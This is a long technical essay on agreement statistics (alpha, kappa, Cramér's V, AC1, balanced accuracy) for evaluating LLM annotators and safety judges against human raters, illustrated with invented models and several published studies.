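The ten people in the invented data have an alpha of 0.56 among themselves. For each model, the table shows the joint alpha after adding the model to the group and the model's average alpha against one person at a time. The averages assume each person says "wrong" 24 times.

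| Model | Joint alpha, ten people and the model | Average alpha, model against each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.30 | −0.73 |

Adding A lowers the joint figure by only 0.07, even though A never judges anything to be wrong. Adding D, which reverses nearly every verdict, lowers it much more, but the result is still positive. The averages in the last column rule out a difficult task as the explanation, but a reader who saw only the 0.30 might suspect one, since three PhD students reached just 0.27 on one of the tasks in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

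The problem gets worse as groups grow. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one person at a time with a model and recalculated alpha for the group. They show that the change in alpha shrinks in proportion to the number of raters. When they replaced people with random labels as a control, alpha fell from 0.199 to 0.164 in a group of 19 people rating films, but only from 0.098 to 0.090 in a group of 43 people judging political statements.

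He and colleagues then tested whether each replacement was equivalent to a person, counting a low p-value as a pass. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini passed on the films (p = 0.004). On the political statements, both the model and the random labels failed, but the random labels came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the model (p = 0.155). With so many raters and so little agreement among them, group alpha was barely useful for telling a person from random labels.

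The better method is to calculate alpha between the model and each person, average the results, and report that average beside the alpha among the people alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* does this for 13 models and three people on 14 text-classification tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the same models scored only 0.29 to 0.44, but the alpha among the people was 0.28.

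With only two people, researchers can report kappa for all three pairs of raters. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), which labels job advertisements, reports one kappa for the two people and one for each person with the model, on the grounds that the three raters are not interchangeable. It also describes agreement between the people as the upper bound of achievable reliability. That claim is too strong, since B's average of 0.61 exceeds the people's 0.56.

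Raw agreement should be reported alongside these averages. C disagrees with a typical person on 20% of scenarios, while two people disagree on 16%, yet the average alpha is the same in both cases. C labels so many scenarios "wrong" that the pooled labels are more evenly split, which raises the disagreement expected by chance and makes C's actual disagreement look smaller by comparison.

### What "chance" means when nobody guesses

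A model with its temperature set to zero doesn't answer at random, and neither does a careful person, so critics conclude that there may be no lucky agreement to remove. B matches the majority on 84 scenarios, and kappa's formula treats about 63 matches as the number expected by chance. But B may have matched all 70 unanimous scenarios by reading them correctly, in which case the correction discounts agreement that wasn't due to chance.

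According to Artstein and Poesio, the assumption that raters' labels would be independent of each other under chance has also drawn much criticism, including from John Uebersax. Some critics doubt that these statistics have any proper use. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites papers with titles such as "When to use Cohen's κ, if ever".

Kappa's baseline is the agreement expected if labels were unrelated to the scenarios, whether or not anyone guessed. If an analyst shuffled B's 100 labels among the scenarios many times, the shuffled labels would match the majority 63.2% of the time on average, which is B's Pe. Kappa measures how far B's actual agreement is from that baseline, relative to the distance between the baseline and perfect agreement. Alpha has a similar baseline, which two sources describe without mentioning guessing. Hayes and Krippendorff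 define alpha's zero as labels that have no statistical relation to the items. The software guide *krippendorffsalpha* writes alpha as a comparison of the average distance between labels on the same item with the average distance between any two labels in the data.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three PhD students read 100 political texts and decided whether each used emotive rhetoric. Their labels matched in 53% of comparisons, and their alpha was −0.02. The students presumably weren't labeling at random, but they understood the question differently. One student's label for a text matched another's label for the same text no more often than it matched labels for other texts.

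This defence justifies kappa's zero point, but reading kappa as the share of items a model answered without guessing would also require a theory of when raters guess. Scoring above zero is not an achievement in itself. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that the relevant test is whether labels fall too far short of perfect agreement to be usable.

An analyst who distrusts baselines that depend on the raters' own labels can use Bennett's S, an older statistic that assumes every label is equally likely, so expected agreement with two labels is always 0.5. But S gives A 0.60 and C 0.52, which again ranks the model that ignores the text higher. Artstein and Poesio add that researchers can raise S by offering labels that nobody uses. An unused "unsure" option would raise A's score from 0.60 to 0.70 without changing any of its answers. Kappa and alpha avoid that flaw, but they depend on how common each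 label is, a problem that Gwet's AC1 is designed to reduce.

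## What Cramér's V measures and when to use it

Cramér's V measures how well a model's labels predict people's labels, so a model whose labels never match people's can still get a high V if they differ in a consistent way.

### From chi-squared to V

Kappa compares the observed number of matches with the expected number. V is based on chi-squared, which compares the observed and expected counts in every cell of the table. The table below shows the observed counts for model B, with the expected counts in brackets.

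| | B: wrong | B: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: wrong | 16 (5.6) | 4 (14.4) | 20 |
| Majority: not wrong | 12 (22.4) | 68 (57.6) | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of items, so the first is 20 × 28 ÷ 100 = 5.6. Chi-squared takes the gap between the two counts in each cell, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

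chi² = 10.4² ÷ 5.6 + 10.4² ÷ 14.4 + 10.4² ÷ 22.4 + 10.4² ÷ 57.6 = 33.5

With ten times as many scenarios in the same proportions, chi-squared would be 335, although B would be no closer to the majority. V removes the effect of the number of items, n, and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = √(chi² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here k is the number of labels each rater uses, or the smaller number if they differ. For B, V is √(33.5 ÷ 100) = 0.58. V is 0 when every observed count equals its expected count, and 1 when one rater's label for an item determines the other's.

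### The lost sign

For two labels, as MathWorld's *Cramér's V* notes, V is the absolute value of the phi coefficient, which machine-learning researchers call the Matthews correlation coefficient. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two raters' labels, with "wrong" coded as 1 and "not wrong" as 0. If a and d are the two matching cells and b and c the other two,

phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

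In a two-by-two table, the gap between observed and expected counts has the same size in every cell, |ad − bc| ÷ n. Putting that gap into the formula for chi-squared gives chi² = n × phi². Squaring removes the sign of phi, so V, the square root of chi² ÷ n, equals the absolute value of phi.

| Model | Chi-squared | Phi | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| B | 33.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
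| C | 31.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| D | 67.4 | −0.82 | 0.82 |

D, which reverses nearly all of the majority's verdicts, has the highest V by a wide margin. Its labels are the most informative of the four. Someone who knew about the reversal could swap the two labels and match the majority on 94 scenarios, ten more than B matches. But a person who asked D for moral advice would get the wrong answer 94 times in 100.

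V is undefined for A because A never uses "wrong". The expected counts for that label are therefore zero, and calculating chi-squared would require dividing by them. Yanagida's *Cramer's V*, a function for the statistics language R, stops with an error in this case. An analyst could reasonably enter 0 by hand, since a label that never varies gives no information about the majority's label, but should tell readers.

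C's V is almost as high as B's, although its kappa is clearly lower (0.48 against 0.57). For two labels, kappa and phi have the same numerator apart from a constant factor, so they always have the same sign. Kappa is closer to zero than phi unless both raters use the labels at the same rates. C uses "wrong" more than twice as often as the majority does, which lowers its kappa more than its V.

With two labels, the simplest remedy for the lost sign is to report phi instead of V.

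### When the labels are in the wrong places

With three or more labels, the association has no single direction, so a plus or minus sign can't be added back to Cramér's V. Suppose people sort 90 wrongful acts by why they are wrong, putting 30 each under "harm", "disrespect" and "broken promise". A model answers "disrespect" whenever people say "harm", "broken promise" whenever they say "disrespect", and "harm" whenever they say "broken promise".

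| | Model: harm | Model: disrespect | Model: broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harm | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| People: disrespect | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| People: broken promise | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The expected count in every cell is 10. The three full cells contribute 40 each to chi-squared and the six empty ones contribute 10 each, so chi-squared is 180. V is √(180 ÷ (90 × 2)) = 1, the highest possible score, yet the model's accuracy is 0. Kappa is (0 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

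If the model instead got "harm" right and swapped the other two labels, V would still be 1, while accuracy would be one third and kappa exactly 0. V stays at 1 in both cases because renaming one rater's labels only changes the order of the rows or columns. Each cell keeps its observed and expected counts, and chi-squared is a sum over all the cells, regardless of which ones contain matches.

Statisticians have objected to chi-squared as a measure of agreement for decades. Jacob Cohen did so in the 1960 paper that introduced kappa, with an example in which two psychologists sorted patients into three diagnoses. Chi-squared for their table was significant, but kappa was −0.09. In *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) call using chi-squared this way "indefensible" because disagreement inflates it as much as agreement does.

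*The Homework Wars* (2025) is a recent example of mistaking association for agreement. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o and human experts coded conversations between parents and children about homework. The paper reports a chi-squared of 1,756 for the behaviour codes and interprets its tiny p-value as "extremely significant agreement". The p-value shows only that the two sets of codes are related, and it would be just as small if GPT-4o had consistently swapped two of the codes. The study's evidence of agreement is its kappa of 0.724 between GPT-4o and the expert consensus.

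### Why small samples inflate V

V tends to come out above zero even when two sets of labels are unrelated, because it cannot be negative and any chance departure from the expected counts raises it. Kappa comes out a little above zero in some samples and a little below in others, so its errors roughly cancel.

Cramér's V can be well above zero in a small sample even when two raters' labels are unrelated. In that case, chi-squared averages about (r − 1)(c − 1), where r and c are the numbers of labels the two raters use. With five labels each, that is 16. On 50 items, a chi-squared of 16 gives a V of √(16 ÷ (50 × 4)), or about 0.28. A study that asked a model 50 five-option survey questions could therefore report a modest association with people's answers when there is none. With 500 questions, the same calculation gives 0.09.

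Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, proposes a correction that subtracts the amount expected by chance:

corrected V = √(max(0, chi² ÷ n − (r − 1)(c − 1) ÷ (n − 1)) ÷ (m − 1))

In this formula, m is the smaller of r − (r − 1)² ÷ (n − 1) and c − (c − 1)² ÷ (n − 1), which are the numbers of labels, slightly reduced. With five labels and 50 items, the correction lowers a V of 0.28 to 0 and a V of 0.50 to 0.43. It hardly changes V for the four invented models; B's falls only from 0.58 to 0.57. In Bergsma's simulations, the corrected version performs about as well as the original on two-by-two tables, and its advantage grows as tables get larger and samples smaller.

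Even after the correction, V can be high by chance in a single sample. With five labels and 50 items, about one in twenty sets of unrelated answers would have a corrected V above 0.23. To see how high V gets by chance, an analyst can shuffle the model's labels among the items many times and recalculate V each time.

*GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of noise in real data. It used V to test whether email counselling conversations written for research resembled real ones, comparing how often counsellors used each strategy. As a baseline, it repeatedly split the real conversations into random halves and compared the halves. V between the halves was 0.10 with nine categories of strategy and 0.20 with 38. V between the research and real conversations was 0.16 and 0.23, so with 38 categories the difference was only slightly larger than the noise.

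### Why "small" and "large" depend on the table

Many researchers describe an association as small, medium or large using thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Cohen set these for a related statistic, w, which is √(chi² ÷ n). V equals w divided by √(k − 1), so the two are equal when k is 2, but V shrinks relative to w as k grows.

| Smaller number of labels (k) | V when w = 0.1 | V when w = 0.3 | V when w = 0.5 |
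|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A V of 0.25 is below "medium" for two labels but counts as "large" for five. Converting the thresholds is better than using the same ones for every table, but Cohen warned that the same w means different things in tables of different sizes, as Steigerwald and colleagues point out. Steigerwald and colleagues chose a stricter scale, on which "medium" starts at about 0.11 for nine categories. On that scale, the V of 0.10 between two halves of their own real data is almost a medium difference. A baseline from the data is more informative than either set of thresholds.

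### Checking whether order or group affects answers

An analyst can use V to test whether the order of the options affects a model's answers, since V can compare variables with different labels, such as list positions and answers.

Rahman and Salam (2025), in *CCD-Bench*, used V to check whether an answer's position affected how often models chose it. They gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten possible answers that reflected the values of ten groups of countries, such as Nordic Europe. Each group's answer appeared equally often in each of the ten positions. If position had no effect, about 10% of the times a model chose a given group's answer, it would have been in each position. V measured the departure from this even spread. It ranged from 0.051 for Nordic Europe to 0.088 for Eastern Europe, and Rahman and Salam called all ten values negligible because they were below 0.10.

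That threshold is too lenient for ten positions. Converted to w, the values run from 0.15 to 0.26, and the highest is close to Cohen's "medium". When models chose the Eastern European answer, it was in first place 15.5% of the time and in eighth place 6.4% of the time. The main finding, that models favour Nordic answers, is still fairly safe because every group had an equal share of the good positions, but the low V adds little support for it.

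Rahman and Salam also tested whether the models' choices depended on the topic of the dilemma, and reported a chi-squared of 256.7 and a V of 0.12. Their table has seven topics and ten groups of countries, so k is 7. With the 36,977 choices they reported, V would be √(256.7 ÷ (36,977 × 6)), or about 0.03, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

A pooled test of option order can also miss changes that cancel out. If reversing the options changes 20 answers from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 20 the other way, the totals stay the same and V between order and answer is 0, even though 40 answers changed. Researchers should therefore report the share of items whose answer changed alongside V.

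*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) examines how models answer questions about the human rights of different groups. How often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to affirm a right was related to whether the group was stateless (p < 0.0001), but V was only 0.057. Dividing chi-squared by V² shows that the test used roughly 4,800 answers, enough to make a very weak association statistically significant. V can also be low because one outcome is rare, so readers need the rate of non-affirmation in each group to judge whether the difference matters.

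### Labels with different names, and swapped keys

V can compare label sets that have no names in common. Suppose people sort moral complaints into three named categories, while a model sorts them into five unnamed clusters. Calculating accuracy or kappa requires first deciding which cluster corresponds to which category, but calculating V does not. V is 1 if every cluster contains complaints from only one category, even if the model has split a category across two clusters.

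Because of this tolerance, a model that put each of 100 complaints in its own cluster would also have a V of 1, although it had sorted nothing. Bergsma's correction accounts for this, because the amount it subtracts for chance in this case equals all of chi² ÷ n.

V is also useful for finding coding errors. A high V with a low or negative kappa means that the model's labels are closely associated with people's but often don't match them. The cause could be a swapped label key, such as when the prompt defines option 1 as "wrong" and the scoring program reads it as "not wrong". D fits that pattern, with a V of 0.82 and a kappa of −0.41. Its marginals are also consistent with a swap, since D's label is "wrong" 78 times and the majority label is "not wrong" 80 times. Banerjee and colleagues recommend comparing the raters' marginals as a first step in any study of agreement.

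The statistics cannot show whether the program or the model is at fault, so an analyst should read some of D's raw answers, starting with the 70 scenarios on which all ten people agreed. If D wrote that a cruel act was wrong and the program recorded "not wrong", the key needs correcting and D is the best of the four models. If D approved of the cruel act, correcting the key would hide a serious misalignment.

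### V in studies of simulated survey respondents

Some studies that compare models with people report V, but they use it to compare patterns of association rather than to score the model's labels against people's. The approach comes from *Out of One, Many* (2022), which had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer US election survey questions as if it were each of the real respondents. The study calculates V between pairs of survey variables, such as party and vote, and compares the values in the human data with those in GPT-3's answers. It does not check whether GPT-3 gave the same answer as the person it was imitating, on the grounds that two draws from the same distribution need not match.

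*Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) applies the same idea to a German survey and adds a Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and people's. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeats the test with many set-ups. For each one, it correlates the V values from the human data with those from the simulated data. A correlation can be perfect even if every simulated association is twice as strong as the real one, so the study also reports the average absolute difference between the two sets of V values.

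Cramér's V has no sign, which is a weakness here too. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 90% of Democrats but 10% of Republicans support a policy. V between party and support is 0.80. It is also 0.80 in a simulated sample where the parties' positions are swapped. Measuring the distance between the overall answer distributions would not reveal the error either, because half of all respondents support the policy in both samples. To detect it, the analyst has to compare the answers within each party.

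Chi-squared can also appear in an alignment score with the opposite meaning. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) scores models by 1 ÷ (1 + chi²), where chi-squared measures how far the model's answer distribution is from the human experts'. A chi-squared of 0 gives a perfect score there, whereas in a table of people's labels against a model's it means the labels are unrelated.

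## Measuring agreement when one label is rare

Kappa and Cramér's V both fall as one label becomes rare. An LLM judge with the same error rates on two data sets can have a kappa of 0.80 on one and 0.43 on the other because the label's prevalence differs.

### Why the rare label is usually the one that matters

Most chatbot replies are harmless and most everyday acts are not wrong, so a random sample contains few of the items that a safety or values study is meant to find. If 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that labels every reply harmless has an accuracy of 0.95 but finds none of the harmful ones.

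A balanced test set is hard to build. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows the labels until people have read the items, and that rare violations are expensive to collect. Discarding harmless items to balance the set wastes labels that people were paid to produce, and repeating harmful ones distorts the data. The problem mostly disappears when a judge picks the better of two replies, because the two possible answers are then about equally common and plain accuracy works well.

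### One judge at four prevalences

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful items and 90% of harmless items. Its *sensitivity* (the share of harmful items it flags) and *specificity* (the share of harmless items it passes) are both 0.90. The table shows the judge's results for 1,000 items.

| Prevalence of "harmful" | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
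|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 855 |

Accuracy is 0.90 in both rows, but chance agreement differs. At 50% prevalence, unrelated labels would match on half the items. At 5% prevalence, 95% of the items are harmless and the judge passes 86% of all items, so unrelated labels would match on (0.95 × 0.86) + (0.05 × 0.14) = 82.4% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.824) ÷ (1 − 0.824) = 0.43.

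| Prevalence | Accuracy | Kappa | V | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 92% |

Three of the statistics stay the same when the proportion of harmful items changes. Accuracy stays at 0.90 only because this judge is equally accurate on both labels. The other two, *Youden's J* and balanced accuracy, stay the same for any judge with fixed error rates, because they combine sensitivity, which is calculated only among harmful items, with specificity, which is calculated only among harmless items. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two, which equals (J + 1) ÷ 2. J is 0 for any judge whose flags are unrelated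 to harm, including one that never flags anything.

V falls because it equals J, without its sign, multiplied by a factor that depends on prevalence. If p is the share of items that are harmful and q is the share that the judge flags, then

V = |J| × √(p(1 − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)))

At 50% prevalence the factor is 1. At 5% it is √(0.0475 ÷ 0.1204), or 0.63, which gives a V of 0.50.

### Two readings of the kappa paradox

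High agreement with a low kappa is the best-known form of the *kappa paradox*. The usual reference is Feinstein and Cicchetti's *High agreement but low Kappa* (1990), which also describes a second paradox, that kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels at different rates. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for this too.

Kappa can be much lower when one label is rare, even if raters agree just as often. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* uses data in which two examiners gave the same answer for 53 of 60 eyes. They both said "yes" 52 times and both said "no" once, and kappa was 0.18. If they had agreed on "yes" 27 times and on "no" 26 times, kappa would have been 0.77.

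Many statisticians consider this a defect. The judge in the table is equally good at recognizing harm in every row, but an analyst who saw only the kappas would think they came from four judges of very different quality. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) gives a similar case, in which two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. At 1% prevalence, the kappa between them is only 0.14. When prevalence is this low, kappa depends more on how common the label is than on whether the raters can find it. Raising prevalence to 2% would increase kappa to 0.25, while making both raters perfect at catching positives at 1% prevalence would increase it only to 0.16.

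The other reading is that kappa should fall. At 50% prevalence, nine in ten of the judge's flags are correct. At 5%, the judge raises 140 flags and 95 of them are false, so someone acting on a flag would usually be acting on a mistake. The flags are less informative even though the judge has not become worse. Erdmann and colleagues recommend interpreting kappa in roughly this way, as the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between items. When nearly all items are harmless, there are few real differences between them, so the judge's errors account for most of the variation.

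Both readings are correct, because sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, while kappa describes the labels the judge produces on a particular population of items. A kappa from one population is therefore a poor guide to kappa in another. In one of Erdmann and colleagues' illustrations, a chest examination with a kappa of 0.50 at 10% prevalence would have a kappa of 0.10 at 1%. They therefore insist that anyone who reports kappa should use a random sample from a clearly defined population.

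At low prevalence, kappa also responds more to false alarms than to misses. At 5% prevalence, halving the judge's false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% would raise kappa from 0.43 to 0.61, while catching every harmful item would raise it only to 0.47. This makes kappa a poor fit for a study in which a miss is the worse error.

### Gwet's AC1 and what it rewards

The usual remedy for the paradox is *AC1*, a statistic proposed by the statistician Gwet. It uses kappa's formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives as

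Pe = (1 ÷ (K − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

Here K is the number of labels and π_k is the average rate at which the raters use label k. With two labels, Pe is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average rate for either label. Pe is at most 0.5, and it approaches zero as one label becomes rarer.

Scott's pi also averages the two raters' rates, but its estimate of chance agreement, Pe, moves in the opposite direction from AC1's. Pi's Pe is π² + (1 − π)², which equals 1 − 2π(1 − π), so for two labels the two estimates always add up to 1. When nearly every label is "harmless", Pe is close to 1 for pi and close to 0 for AC1.

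In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet argues that chance agreement arises only when raters classify an item without really using the method they were given. Two doctors who find no disorder in 95% of patients have probably examined them, and the high percentage doesn't suggest that they guessed. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* supports AC1 using diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. Their kappas ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 and their AC1s from 0.76 to 1.00, which the paper describes as more in line with the raw agreement. But staying close to raw agreement is a doubtful advantage, because AC1 is supposed to correct raw agreement for chance.

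A judge that never flags anything is a good test of AC1. At 5% prevalence, it gets a higher AC1 than a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity. The 90% judge flags 14% of items, so π is 0.095, Pe is 0.172 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.172) ÷ (1 − 0.172) = 0.88. For the judge that never flags anything, π is 0.025, Pe is 0.049 and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.049) ÷ (1 − 0.049) = 0.95.

| Prevalence | Judge, kappa | Judge, AC1 | Silent judge, kappa | Silent judge, AC1 |
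|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 |

Below a prevalence of about 12%, AC1 is higher for the silent judge than for the one that catches nine harmful items in ten. The same thing happens with the 100 invented scenarios, where 20% of the majority labels are "wrong". Model A, which never labels a scenario "wrong", has an AC1 of 0.76, and model B has 0.75, even though B is more accurate (0.84 to 0.80). A's AC1 is higher because its one-sided labels give it a lower estimate of chance agreement, 0.18 compared with 0.36 for B.

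AC1 can also be high when two raters never agree that an item is harmful. Suppose each rater flags five items out of 100, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90, so AC1 is 0.89, while kappa is −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also reports that when every agreement is on the same label, AC1 is close to raw agreement and kappa is below zero.

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), another popular adjustment, is the same statistic as Bennett's S, so it does no better. For two labels, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1. At 5% prevalence, that is 0.80 for the judge and 0.90 for the silent one.

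AC1 is defensible for estimating how often two raters would make the same decision on a population of mostly easy items, provided other evidence shows that both read the items and can recognize the rare label. Two trained annotators who have each passed a test with many harmful replies would meet this condition. Readers still need the two-by-two table. AC1 is a poor choice for ranking models or judges, because a model can raise its score by using the rare label less.

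Researchers who use AC1 should not interpret it on kappa's scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two are not comparable and that the verbal grades for kappa don't apply to AC1. Those grades would rate the judge's agreement "moderate" by its kappa of 0.43 but "almost perfect" by its AC1 of 0.88.

### Choosing a judge with balanced accuracy or Youden's J

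Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy in a common situation, where a judge labels replies from several models so that researchers can compare how often each model misbehaves. If the true rate of violations is x, the judge will measure a rate of

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The judge in the tables would report 14% for a model whose true rate is 5%, and 18% for one whose true rate is 10%. Both figures are too high, but the gap between them is 4 points, which is the true gap of 5 points multiplied by J. A judge with a J of 0.80 shrinks differences to 80% of their true size, whatever the prevalence. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by J. For the first model, (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 gives 0.05.

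They reject kappa and alpha, which measure consistency between raters, and argue that there is no reason to correct for chance if the true labels are known. Erdmann and colleagues agree that sensitivity and specificity are better than kappa when a gold standard exists, but data on human values rarely have one. When the reference is a majority label, sensitivity is only the proportion of the majority's "wrong" verdicts that the model matches.

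Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with two judges tested on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Judge B has higher accuracy, F1 and kappa than Judge A. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.42 for Judge B and 0.38 for Judge A. Collot and colleagues conclude that using these statistics to choose a judge leads to the wrong choice, because Judge A preserves more of the difference between models.

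That conclusion leaves out sampling noise. Suppose each judge reads 1,000 replies from a model with a true violation rate of 5% and 1,000 from one with 10%. Judge A would measure a gap of about 3.1 points and Judge B a gap of about 2.5. But Judge A's extra false alarms also make its rates noisier, so the standard error of its gap is about 1.8 points, compared with about 1.4 for Judge B. Each gap is about 1.7 standard errors wide, so the two judges are about equally good at telling the models apart. Phi, the signed version of V, tracks this ratio when it is calculated at the prevalence found in the models' replies. On the test set, phi is almost the same for both judges (0.43 and 0.42).

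The broader evidence for balanced accuracy comes from a simulation of 100,000 cases, each with three judges and five models. In 75% of cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 71% for the average of the two labels' F1 scores, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1 on violations alone. The simulation didn't include phi or kappa. It also drew each judge's error rates at random from the full range between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated judges were far worse than any a researcher would consider using.

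Balanced accuracy still has two advantages. A judge can't raise it above 0.50 by flagging nothing, and researchers can compare judges tested on sets with different prevalences if the harmful items are about equally hard to recognize. But it is less stable when there are few harmful items. A random sample of 100 items at 5% prevalence contains about five, so each miss lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.10.

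Balanced accuracy can also change which model ranks first. Among the four invented models, C has the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.85, compared with 0.825 for B, although B has the higher kappa. This happens because balanced accuracy divides C's 24 false accusations by 80 scenarios but B's four misses by only 20.

### Three studies with skewed labels

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports Krippendorff's alpha and raw agreement together because skewed labels can push alpha and kappa down. Six judges assessed the same chatbot responses in six languages, and the study measured whether each judge's answers stayed the same across languages. The chatbot almost never refused requests involving advice in regulated fields or automated decisions. When asked whether the chatbot had refused, the judge Command-A gave matching answers across languages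 in 99.89% of comparisons, with an alpha of 0.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching answers in 99.88%, but its alpha was 0.86.

The difference between those two alphas comes from very few labels. Each judge gave about 1,800 labels, covering 300 responses in six languages. Command-A's figures are consistent with a single "yes" label, and Gemini's with seven, six of them on the same response. An alpha of 0.00 here doesn't show that Command-A is bad at recognizing refusals, because there were almost no refusals in the data.

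Raw agreement helps distinguish that case from real disagreement. When the six judges decided whether the English responses in the same category were safe, alpha between judges was −0.04 and raw agreement was only 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe, and the other judges did not. The study also warns against relying on high raw agreement alone, which would have made the judges look much more consistent than they were.

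In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could assess chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, using seven yes-or-no criteria such as whether a reply validated a delusion. They expected the judges to answer "no" too often and chose kappa over F1 because they considered it robust to label imbalance. Kappa between each judge and the labels two people had agreed on was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Before the two people settled their differences, kappa between them was 0.80.

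A judge that always says "no" gets a kappa of 0, but kappa still depends on prevalence, which is how often a criterion applies. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, and readers need to know each criterion's prevalence before they can attribute that range to the judges. Each criterion also had only 64 replies.

Pooling criteria can create the opposite problem. Suppose one criterion applies to 90% of replies and another to 10%. A judge that always outputs "yes" for the common one and "no" for the rare one has a kappa of 0 on each. Pooled over both, its accuracy is 0.90, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80, even though its answers don't depend on the replies. Reese and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting each criterion separately.

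*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of a prevalence effect in real data. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to find survey responses from people whose attitude to a policy had been settled before the study. The model flagged 10.3% of all responses, so a random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20 positives. The researchers instead drew 100 responses at random and added another 100 that included 55 flagged by an earlier version of the prompt. Two people then labelled all 200.

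| | All 200: raw agreement | All 200: kappa | Random 100: raw agreement | Random 100: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and rater A | 96.0% | 0.91 | 95.0% | 0.71 |
| Model and rater B | 91.5% | 0.80 | 93.0% | 0.66 |
| Rater A and rater B | 92.5% | 0.83 | 96.0% | 0.80 |

The model agreed with rater B slightly more often on the random responses, but kappa was lower because only about one response in ten was positive. The 95% confidence intervals for the model's two kappas on the random sample are wide (0.39 to 0.93 and 0.39 to 0.86).

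Rarity explains only part of the drop. The published counts imply that the model missed 5 of the 13 responses that rater B flagged in the random half, but only 4 of 49 in the enriched half. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that choosing items by the model's own labels can inflate agreement with it, because positives that the model misses are less likely to enter the sample. Balanced accuracy would not have solved this, since against rater B it also falls, from 0.90 in the enriched half to 0.80 in the random half. Researchers who need more positives should find them without relying on the model being evaluated, for example through user complaints or a keyword search.

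### Which number to report

A report should give sensitivity and specificity first, with the number of items behind each. These two rates and the prevalence determine every proportion in the two-by-two table, so readers can calculate any of the other statistics, including their values at a different prevalence. For example, the safety judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* had a sensitivity and specificity of both about 0.95 and a kappa of 0.78, with 9.7% of the responses unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe, with the same error rates, kappa would have been 0.28.

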